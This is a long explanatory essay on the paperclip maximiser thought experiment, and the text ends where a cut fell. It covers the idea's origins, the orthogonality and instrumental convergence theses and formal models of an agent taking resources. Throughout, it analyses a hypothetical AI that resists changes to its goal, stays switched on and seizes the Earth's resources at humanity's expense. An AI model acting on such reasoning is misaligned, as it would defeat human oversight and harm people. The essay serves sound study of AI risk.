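# The paperclip maximiser, and whether it would leave any of the universe for other values

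## What is the paperclip maximiser, and what does it claim?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial superintelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The agent turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. People die because their bodies, food and planet are raw material, not because the agent bears them ill will. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example in 2003, and it has since become known outside philosophy. In a popular 2017 online game, players run the paperclip business themselves. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* traces the game to a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

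People argue about both the start of this story, where a very clever machine wants something very silly, and its end. Perhaps the agent would reserve a planet, a star or some share of its resources for purposes other than paperclips.

### Bostrom's two passages

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page conference paper that Bostrom calls a cartoonish sketch, mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom writes that a machine could serve humanity with no urge to rebel, and that it could equally have some "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and resist with all its might any attempt to change it. The example shows only that such a mind is possible, and it involves no harm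 to the Earth.

Three pages later, paperclips come up again in Bostrom's list of what could go wrong when people build a superintelligence. A group might design it to serve only themselves. Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goal system and build a machine whose top goal is making paperclips, which then converts all of the Earth, and after that more and more of space, into manufacturing facilities. He does not say what the mistake was. To explain how the machine could take over the planet, he relies on an earlier paragraph, which argues that the first superintelligence would plan better than anyone and could invent new technologies. It would therefore quite possibly be "unrivalled", able to kill, persuade or block anyone who stood in its way. The paper spends only a few sentences defending the assumption that the machine would have such enormous power.

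*Paperclip maximizer*, an older wiki page on LessWrong (a discussion site about rationality and AI), explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries no emotional load, unlike winning wars. The page also lists other goals that make the same point. A machine whose only goal is to eliminate cancer could do it by vaporising every human. One whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers, and one that maximises smiles might cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In each case the goal sounds harmless or even kind, and the machine does the damage without malice. The argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence to make paperclips.

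### Who thought of it, and the version with squiggles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that as far as he knows he was the first to say "paperclips", but that it could have been Bostrom. He says this in MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018).

The records partly support his account. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, about hostile AIs that would be "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that opened more than four months later. But authors write conference papers well in advance, so the March message doesn't settle who had the idea first. Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works and credits nobody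 for the paperclips. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 for an even earlier message he remembered writing, and nobody seems to have produced it. The wiki page's edit history shows that LessWrong contributors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, then Yudkowsky alone. Going by the dated evidence, Yudkowsky made the earliest known mention of paperclips, and Bostrom wrote the earliest known version of the story in which they consume the Earth.

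The two men also drew different lessons from it, which matters more than who thought of it first. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had been answering someone who felt that humans have no business constraining things smarter than themselves, since whatever such things create will be worthwhile. He said he had a great deal of sympathy with this sentiment, and he once held a fierce form of it. In a December 1998 message, he had argued that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He later answered that a mind picked more or less at random and made much more powerful would create nothing worthwhile. It might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

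In that version, the developers don't ask for paperclips. They train the system towards some other goal, adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour looks right, but it ends up with a goal they never chose. The editors of LessWrong's wiki have since renamed their page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* to fit this version, and it now concerns meaningless molecular squiggles. They distinguish the two readings with terms from AI safety research. In an outer alignment failure, people give a machine the wrong goal, as Bostrom's programmers do. In an inner alignment failure, people give it one goal but it develops a different one internally.

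Yudkowsky objects to the popular retelling in which an AI in charge of a paperclip factory takes over the universe. He told Harris that the first general AI will come out of a laboratory dedicated to building one, and that the people there are not foolish enough to ask it for paperclips. That seems right, but his account of what he originally meant rests on his memory, because the March 2003 message contains no molecular shapes and no goal that arises by chance. The difference between the readings matters in practice because more careful instructions would prevent Bostrom's accident but not Yudkowsky's. Once the agent exists and wants only the one shape, the rest of the story is the same in both.

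### Goals, utility and maximisers

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as someone who loves swimming in the sea wants to swim. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps with a final goal, as the swimmer wants the bus fare to the beach. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose final goal is to fetch coffee has an instrumental reason to stay switched on, even if it doesn't fear death.

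A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter might give 10 to arriving on time and dry, 6 to arriving on time and wet, and 0 to arriving late. A maximiser is an agent that picks the available plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If cycling always gets the commuter there on time but there is a 50% chance she gets rained on, its expected utility is 8. The bus keeps her dry but is late three days in ten, so its expected utility is 7, and she would cycle if she were a maximiser.

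For the paperclip agent there is an exact function. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a page that he wrote with other editors, multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip number *i* lasts *t*ᵢ seconds and there are *N* of them in all, then

U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_N

Much of the thought experiment follows from this function. It is linear, so the ten-billionth paperclip adds exactly as much as the first if they last equally long. An agent with this function prefers an even chance of three million paperclips to the certainty of one million, and no number of paperclips is enough for it to stop. Only paperclips count in the sum, so forests and people are worth zero in themselves, and the agent is indifferent to them rather than hostile. The agent doesn't have to be all-knowing. Yudkowsky allows for a bounded maximiser,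 which has limits on what it can work out but always prefers, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

### The argument as a chain

Bostrom's 2003 passages cover the beginning and end of the story but little of the middle, and they assume an agent that nobody can stop. The LessWrong editors describe two ways such an agent might arise. It could keep improving its own intelligence, because a more intelligent agent can make more paperclips, until it is far above human level. Or society could become so automated that a machine of moderate ability takes over by some narrow trick. Assuming an agent gains this power by either route, the rest of the argument has five steps.

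1. The goal can be anything. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
2. Resources serve almost any goal. Matter and energy are useful for making paperclips, and equally for proving theorems or curing diseases. Instrumental convergence is the name for the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources.
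3. The agent never has enough, because each further paperclip counts as much as the last.
4. What the goal omits is lost. The same atoms cannot be both a forest and a paperclip factory, and the forest scores nothing.
5. Nothing inside or outside the agent makes it spare a region. It has no other final goal for whose sake it might hold back, and nobody else is strong enough to make it stop or to strike a bargain with it.

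The 2003 paper provides part of the support for the last link. Bostrom argues that an agent judges its options by its current goals. If its top goal is X, it will not rationally turn itself into something that wants Y when doing so would make X less likely. He was explaining why a friendly machine would stay friendly, but the reasoning applies equally to a machine that wants paperclips, and implies that it would not outgrow its goal. Bostrom limits the argument to agents with a definite structure of goals and one clear top goal, and says humans may not be like that.

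A reader can doubt any one of these links and accept the others. Someone who thinks that a great mind would see the pointlessness of paperclips rejects the opening claim. Someone else may grant the silly goal but imagine an agent that is content with a million paperclips. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, doubts that such a goal must produce a barren world, and suspects that a world committed to making paperclips "would be surprisingly rich". He may be right for a time, but a maximiser would keep those riches only as long as they helped it make more paperclips. A reader could also accept everything up to the last step and still think that the agent would leave a reserve, out of some faint concern for others or because somebody gave it an incentive.

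In 2016 Yudkowsky himself set out the case for worrying about AI as a list of separate statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan answered point by point on Econlib (2016), an economics site, and wrote in one reply that he found the prospect no scarier than the "un-nice governments" that already exist. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter, not bare possibility.

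The argument needs all five links to hold, so it can be improbable even if each link is likely. If each had a probability of 80 per cent and they were independent, the whole argument would have a probability of about 33 per cent. But the links aren't independent, because several depend on the same assumption about the agent. If it maximises the sum above, it follows that it can never have enough, that it puts no value on anything the sum leaves out, and that it has no motive of its own to hold back. If it doesn't, those three claims may well all be false.

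### Survival and share

If a step near the end of the chain fails and the agent does leave something alone, the next question is how much. Whether humans survive in some corner of the universe is a separate question from whether values other than paperclips keep a sizeable share of it.

Whether humanity survives is a separate question from how much of the universe is left for other values. An agent that left the solar system alone and used everything else it could reach would leave humanity alive, but with only one star out of the hundred billion or more in this galaxy alone, so other values would have lost almost everything. A machine could also conceivably kill every human and then fill the galaxies with creatures who lead good lives.

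An edit to the LessWrong page in April 2023 changed its claim from one about human survival to one about how much of the future's potential would be lost. The older text states that any future general AI must have human values as its final goal "if it is not to destroy us". The newer text states that an AI with full power over the "lightcone", roughly everything that it could ever affect, must have something sufficiently close to human values if it is not to destroy "most potential from a human perspective". The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* lists the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as the editor. A machine with paperclip values that spared one inhabited planet would refute the older claim but not the newer one.

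Bostrom's paper raises both concerns. Discussing how a friendly superintelligence should divide its benefits, he remarks that even a tiny share would be enough to guarantee everyone a very long and very good life. He was not writing about a paperclip maximiser, but the same arithmetic applies, and a tiny part of the universe would be plenty for the people now alive. He also warns of a "false utopia", a future that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing, though people might well be alive in it.

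A spared planet would therefore preserve nearly everything that matters to somebody who cares mainly about the people alive today, but only a negligible share of what matters to somebody who counts all the lives the universe could hold. If someone argues that the agent would leave a reserve, we need to know how large it would be before we can tell which of these people should be reassured.

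## Can a very intelligent agent have a goal as empty as making paperclips?

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defends in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, is his answer to the many people who object that a very intelligent agent could not want something as stupid as paperclips. If they are right, the question of what the agent would leave for others doesn't arise, because it would eventually see that paperclips are pointless and find something better to do with the universe.

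### What the thesis covers

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, like the two axes of a graph. He claims that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or dim it is, but he qualifies this with the phrases "more or less" and "in principle". "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very dim system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. "In principle" means that these combinations are logically possible. He adds in a footnote that even someone who knew how to build the intelligence might not find it easy to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

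The answer depends a lot on what Bostrom means by intelligence. He means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or decency. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that the man could still be intelligent, since he could plan his life very well and book all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

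If intelligence means the ability to predict and plan, the argument is to some extent won by definition. But that ability is what would make the machine dangerous. A system that predicts and plans better than everyone else can take the world's steel whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

The thesis is supported by the view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act and that some desire is also needed. If Hume is right, a machine could learn everything there is to know about what is good and still not want to do it. Bostrom welcomes this support but says he doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also suggests that someone might build a system so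 alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, and make it pursue any goal they liked. This last suggestion is the weakest, since the dispute is more or less about whether anyone could do that.

### Swapping the score

The most direct argument for the thesis is a recipe for building the agent. Imagine a machine in charge of a tonne of steel wire. It is a maximiser, so it carries out the plan with the highest expected utility. In symbols, that is the plan *p* for which

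Σ P(*o* | *p*) × S(*o*)

is largest, where P(*o* | *p*) is the probability of outcome *o* if it follows plan *p*, S(*o*) is the score of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. What the machine knows about the world is in P, and what it wants is in S.

A machine might predict that one plan would turn its wire into a million paperclips, another into ten hospital beds, and a third into half of each. If its scoring rule counts beds, it makes beds. Replacing that rule with one that counts paperclips would make it produce paperclips instead, without changing any of its predictions. A more intelligent machine would think of more plans and predict their results more accurately, which would help it score higher under either rule. So replacing the scoring rule in the best planner anyone could build for a kind purpose would produce an equally capable planner whose goal is to make paperclips.

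But real minds may not have a separate part that scores outcomes. People don't have one, and a neural network need not. Stuart Armstrong accepts this in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) and tries to defend the orthogonality thesis without assuming such a part. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

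Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeker that works with any reward signal. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. But suppose an agent like it designed a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve the agent's goal. That machine would be the intelligent, real-world agent that the thesis requires. The argument depends on the designer succeeding, and someone who thinks that intelligence and good goals always go together will say that it would fail.

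Armstrong argues that this person must accept that there is some goal such that no efficient agent with that goal could ever exist. It would follow that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not build one, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Nor could a society of highly motivated people pursue the goal effectively. Armstrong thinks that this last claim goes against everything we know about human nature, and it is hard to disagree with him.

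Armstrong also points out that people with a gun to their heads will do almost anything, without becoming less intelligent. A programmer could build the same arrangement into one program, in which a simple routine checks progress towards the goal and threatens to delete a clever routine that wants above all to survive. Another of his arguments uses an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions about what would happen if someone did this or that. If a machine of ordinary ability that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle which of its options leads to the most of them, the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. To rule this out, one would have to think that nobody could ever build an oracle, or that it would always trick whoever consulted it. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, not to have proved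 it, which seems fair.

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a planner equally good at serving every goal would need an impractically large amount of resources, and that real designs trade some of that generality for efficiency. This is a good reason not to expect every powerful system to have a detachable goal. A paperclip maximiser is still possible, since a planner could specialise in paperclips.

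### Would moral knowledge change its mind?

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them. One such fact may be that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, in which case a superintelligence ought to find out. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral facts with theorems, which are the same whether a human or a machine proves them. If moral realism is true, the paper gives a "decent chance", but not a certainty, that humans and AI would come to agree about values, because it would still be an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

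The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) sets out three conditions for this objection to succeed in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Moral facts must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them must be compelled to act on them. The last condition is a form of moral internalism. Häggström calls the three together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that they all hold, but grants that if they did, most of his own defence of the paperclip story would fail.

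Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, around 27 per cent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser might be neither.

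Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't help. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice, but feel no pull towards doing what is right. Strong internalists usually accept that someone like this could exist, but they deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to do anything, because on their view a sincere judgement comes with a motive. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

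That deals with internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgement, but someone could hold the bolder view that really grasping a moral truth changes what any mind wants. Bostrom replies that a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths fully. The objector then has to show that skill at planning comes with that faculty, which is much harder than showing that there are moral facts.

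It also isn't clear that we should hope the objector is right. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. Human brains are an inefficient way of producing pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine would have reason to replace us with matter arranged to produce it more efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested letting the machine have almost all of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, and keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals. This reserve would exist because people had written it into the machine's goal beforehand.

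Häggström advises putting a probability on the Tall Order and lowering one's estimate of the danger to match. Someone who gives it one chance in four should cut the estimate by at most about a quarter, which is a real reduction but not enough to justify abandoning precautions.

### Would it think better of the goal?

People sometimes give up a goal after examining it closely. A superintelligence could surely do the same, and the goal of making paperclips seems unlikely to survive much scrutiny.

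The standard reply, from Bostrom's 2003 paper, is that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Häggström gives the example of a maximiser that is prompted to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a test of which goal is better, and its only test is how many paperclips would result. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal, even though it fully understands the question.

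The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow focus on paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what his critics dispute. The answer does show that thinking about its goal doesn't by itself give a maximiser a reason to drop it, but it doesn't rule out that something else would dislodge the goal.

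A paperclip maximiser may sometimes have reason to change its goal in order to get more paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser would accept, according to the usual theories of rational choice. Bostrom lists milder cases. An agent might change its goals so that partners who can inspect them will trust it to keep a bargain, or it might delete part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. In each example, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has, not because those goals are empty.

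Humans are still an awkward example, since we revise our aims without anyone threatening us. Bostrom's explanation is that we may not have a clear top goal. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for air and food, which we don't revise, but hunger strikers make that hard to believe. His less interesting but safer alternative is that machines may be built differently from us.

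The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this reply in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will stop wanting to unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all that day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she does nothing, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so on their view she has made no mistake. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper answers that her mistake was not pressing the button, because she still wanted the wall blue then and knowingly chose something that would stop it from happening.

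A bit of notation from the same discussion makes the disagreement clearer. Let V₀ be the agent's present way of scoring the world, Vₜ the way it will score the world on day *t*, and sₜ the state of the world on that day. An agent might try to maximise either of two totals:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 10 paperclips a day and has 100 days left. After the first day, it could switch its goal to baking cakes, which it can do at 20 a day. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, it will keep that goal, because keeping it yields 1,000 paperclips and switching yields only 10. If it scores each day by the goal it will have that day, it will switch, because switching scores 1,990 and keeping its goal scores 1,000. Under this second method, it would do even better by adopting a goal that takes no effort.

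The paperclip maximiser judges the future by its present standard. Its utility function adds up paperclips over the whole lifetime of the universe, whatever the agent later wants, so it would lose nearly everything it values by changing its goal. Southan and his colleagues may be right that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. In the discussion, Southan allows that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias towards keeping them, though a bias is much weaker than a guarantee.

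### Two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) suspect that the argument that superintelligence threatens humanity uses "intelligence" in two different senses. In their view, the claim that a superintelligence would escape our control relies on general intelligence, meaning everything humans can do and more. The claim that it could have any goal relies only on instrumental intelligence, the skill of getting what one already wants. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals as we do, whereas a merely instrumental one might stay inside its task, like a chess program, and never threaten anybody.

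Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, this machine can work out that it would win if it bribed its opponent, and that it could rob a bank to pay for the bribe. It can also work out that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never seems to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this line between what the machine can and can't work out arbitrary. They have a point, because a system that can plan a bank robbery is already reasoning about much more than Go.

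Häggström replies that the machine can consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent agent is, for example, *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "utility" means games won, and a clever machine will reject it. If "utility" means something else, such as pleasure minus suffering, the machine can agree that the statement is true and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

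I think this answers the charge of trickery. A single notion of intelligence, broad enough to include excellent moral reasoning, works in both halves of the argument, so long as the agent has no motive to act on its moral conclusions. But Häggström's reply takes "better" to mean better by the standard of some goal. If there is also a kind of better that depends on nobody's goals and motivates anyone who recognises it, then Müller and Cannon are right. Their objection then amounts to the Tall Order.

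### Ethics as an attractor

A machine could become ethical without being argued into it. Armstrong reports a 2008 proposal by Waser that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that any AI that starts within some mild constraints will drift towards them, as a marble placed anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom.

If superintelligences drift towards ethical goals, the drift must be remarkably strong. Armstrong argues that a designer who wants paperclips and suspects such a drift will do everything possible to prevent it, and so will a paperclip machine that is improving its own intelligence. For the attractor view to be right, nearly all of them must fail. He also asks why the drift should narrow the range of goals. If designers can't get the goals they aim for, their mistakes might produce a wider range instead. He quotes an online commenter who doubted that a chess computer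 would ever start feeding the hungry, however good it got at chess.

The benefits of cooperation may not pull an agent toward other values. Nearly any agent does better if others will work with it, but Armstrong argues that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once it was no longer useful. The proposal also covers only agents that meet its mild constraints, and an agent that starts out wanting only paperclips may not meet them.

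Still, goals could tend to drift without all ending up in one place. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the true morality if the Tall Order is. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, in which case designers would need to start the machine near a good one. Armstrong finds it more plausible that some goals are out of reach than that all superintelligences converge. But this would be reassuring only if every goal that leaves people out were unreachable, and making paperclips is just one such goal.

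### Possible, buildable, likely

Some critics argue only that a paperclip maximiser is unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the scenario "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Dung describes a related argument from the philosopher Peter Railton. Drawing on evidence about psychopaths, Railton suggests that creatures learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation together, so that an engineer couldn't easily remove one ability without damaging the other. Both objections are about which minds we should expect to get, so neither contradicts the thesis as Bostrom worded it.

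History is also poor evidence that intelligence leads to good goals. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. Even if clever people are nicer on average, that is poor evidence about machines that don't have human brains, because people's brains are all very similar. Bostrom remarks that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though their personalities seem about as different as two can be.

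People tend to confuse three claims: that a superintelligence with an empty goal is possible, that it would be no harder to build than a kind one, and that we are likely to get one. The name "orthogonality thesis" adds to the confusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that many readers take "orthogonal" in its statistical sense of "uncorrelated", and so mistake a claim about which minds are possible for a claim that safe AI is extremely improbable.

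The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom goes further in his conclusion, saying that a machine whose only goal concerns the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one whose goal is human welfare. This is plausible for a machine that lets its designers plug in a scoring function, since counting digits takes a few lines of code and nobody knows how to write down human welfare. But it is a separate claim about engineering, and Armstrong notes that real designers will be aiming at a narrow range of goals.

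As for how likely such a goal is, *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that current training methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. Only evidence about how training works could establish that. Dung thinks such evidence exists, because engineers can train a system to pursue more or less any reward, even a meaningless one such as collecting points by going round in circles in a video game. He leaves open whether they could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence that way.

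How strong a claim we need about the goals an intelligent agent can have depends on the conclusion we want to draw. We can ask what a paperclip maximiser would do with a spare planet as long as one could exist. To conclude that building a superintelligence is dangerous, we need a fair probability that its goal will leave people out, though the goal need not involve paperclips. The case for danger would be stronger if such machines were no harder to build than kind ones, but it doesn't depend on that, since people make plenty of difficult things by accident. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* grants for the sake of argument that an intelligent agent could have any goal, and points out that showing danger still requires an account of what it is to promote a goal.

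*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reads the thesis modestly, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. That much seems right, and it removes one reason for reassurance. But if a very intelligent machine could want only paperclips, another could want paperclips and also care slightly about people's welfare, and its intelligence wouldn't make it stop caring.

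## Why would it take resources from places it does not care about?

A paperclip maximiser is indifferent to forests and people, but indifference doesn't usually lead anyone to destroy things. Most of us are indifferent to the far side of the Moon, and we leave it alone. Someone could accept that a superintelligence might have a pointless goal and still expect it to settle somewhere with plenty of iron and ignore us.

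We leave the far side of the Moon alone mainly because mining it would cost far more than the material is worth to us. That reason would not apply to a paperclip maximiser that could get more resources from mining there than it used. It could turn the surplus into paperclips, and because it wants only paperclips, it would have no other reason to hold back.

### Goals that many agents share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general version of this argument in 2008. He listed several "basic AI drives", which are things nearly any sufficiently capable AI would have reason to do, whatever its purpose and whether or not it feels any urge to do them. They include staying in working order, protecting its goal and gathering resources.

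Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. He argued that certain things would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals, a better mind, better technology and more resources.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a comparison with chess to answer critics who object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Because a strong chess program plays so much better than a weak player, the player can't predict its next move but can be very confident that it will win. Likewise, we may have no idea how a superintelligence would get hold of the world's iron and still expect it to succeed.

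### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave part of the universe alone. Their model universe has a fixed number of regions, each in some state, such as "forest" or "covered in solar panels". At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there, and an action may use up resources or produce more. Resources include technology as well as matter and energy. The model can also represent space travel, since the agent may be unable to affect distant regions until it has acquired the means of getting there.

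When the agent has finished, it scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region *i*, and Uᵢ is the agent's function for scoring it. The agent follows the possible plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same in every state, so a city there adds as much to the total as a crater.

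The other definitions concern resources. A null action, such as waiting, produces no new resources. A cheap lunch is a course of action in one region that returns any resources it borrows and produces something extra at least once. If it doesn't need to borrow anything, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Their formal definition is a little stricter, because it requires borrowed resources to be returned at every step, but the example fits if the whole period of building and returning the energy is treated as a single step.

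The first result, Lemma 1, concerns an agent whose plan takes nothing from some region. Suppose that region has a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves idle. The agent can add the lunch to its plan because it gets back everything it borrows and can still carry out all its other actions on time. Every other region ends up exactly as before. The region with the lunch may be ruined, but the agent doesn't care about that region, so the agent's total utility doesn't change.

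This shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the lunch, so it might still choose to leave the resources to us. The main theorem gives a condition under which leaving them is worse. Let *u* be the highest total the agent can get from the other regions without using anything from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from this region. A plan that takes nothing from the region can score at most *u* elsewhere, while the plan with the lunch scores more. The region itself adds the same amount either way, so a plan that takes nothing can't be optimal.

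The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes *something*. Collecting fallen branches or buying timber from the people who live there would be enough. To conclude that the agent strips the forest bare, we have to apply the theorem again to smaller and smaller regions. If we divide the forest into plots, the agent will take from every plot that would let it make one more paperclip than it could otherwise.

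### Three paperclips' worth of concern

Suppose the agent holds 10 units of material, each enough to make one paperclip, and people live in a nearby region. Stripping that region would use 2 units and return 5, so the agent would spare it only if it valued doing so more than three extra paperclips.

If the agent leaves the region alone, it makes 10 paperclips. If it strips the region, it makes 10 − 2 + 5 = 13. An indifferent agent therefore strips the region, for a net gain of 3.

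Now suppose the agent cares a little about the region, valuing it as much as *w* paperclips if untouched and at nothing if stripped. Leaving the region alone is then worth 10 + *w*, and stripping it is still worth 13. The agent spares the region only if *w* is at least 3, and at exactly 3 it has no preference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general version as their third theorem. If a region's resources would let the agent gain more elsewhere than the region's own state can change the agent's total, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

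How much the agent already has makes no difference to this comparison. With ten billion units instead of ten, it would still gain 3 paperclips by stripping the region. This is a problem for the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave us alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent can take the resources elsewhere and ours as well. Anyone who claims it would leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. That is hard to believe, because each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

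Abundance elsewhere might still delay the agent's arrival in our region. Suppose the agent has only 2 units, and an uninhabited region would return 9 units for 2. It goes there first, then comes to our region with 9 units, uses 2 and gets back 5, ending with 12. The theorem allows for this because it applies only when the agent can take a region's resources by using resources that would otherwise be idle. If the agent had a better use for every unit until time ran out, it would never come to our region.

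Better technology, however, makes the region harder to protect. If the agent learns to extract 500 units from the region using the same 2 units, *w* has to be at least 498 to protect it. A concern strong enough to protect people at first could later be far too weak, even though the agent cares about them as much as before.

### A region the agent values

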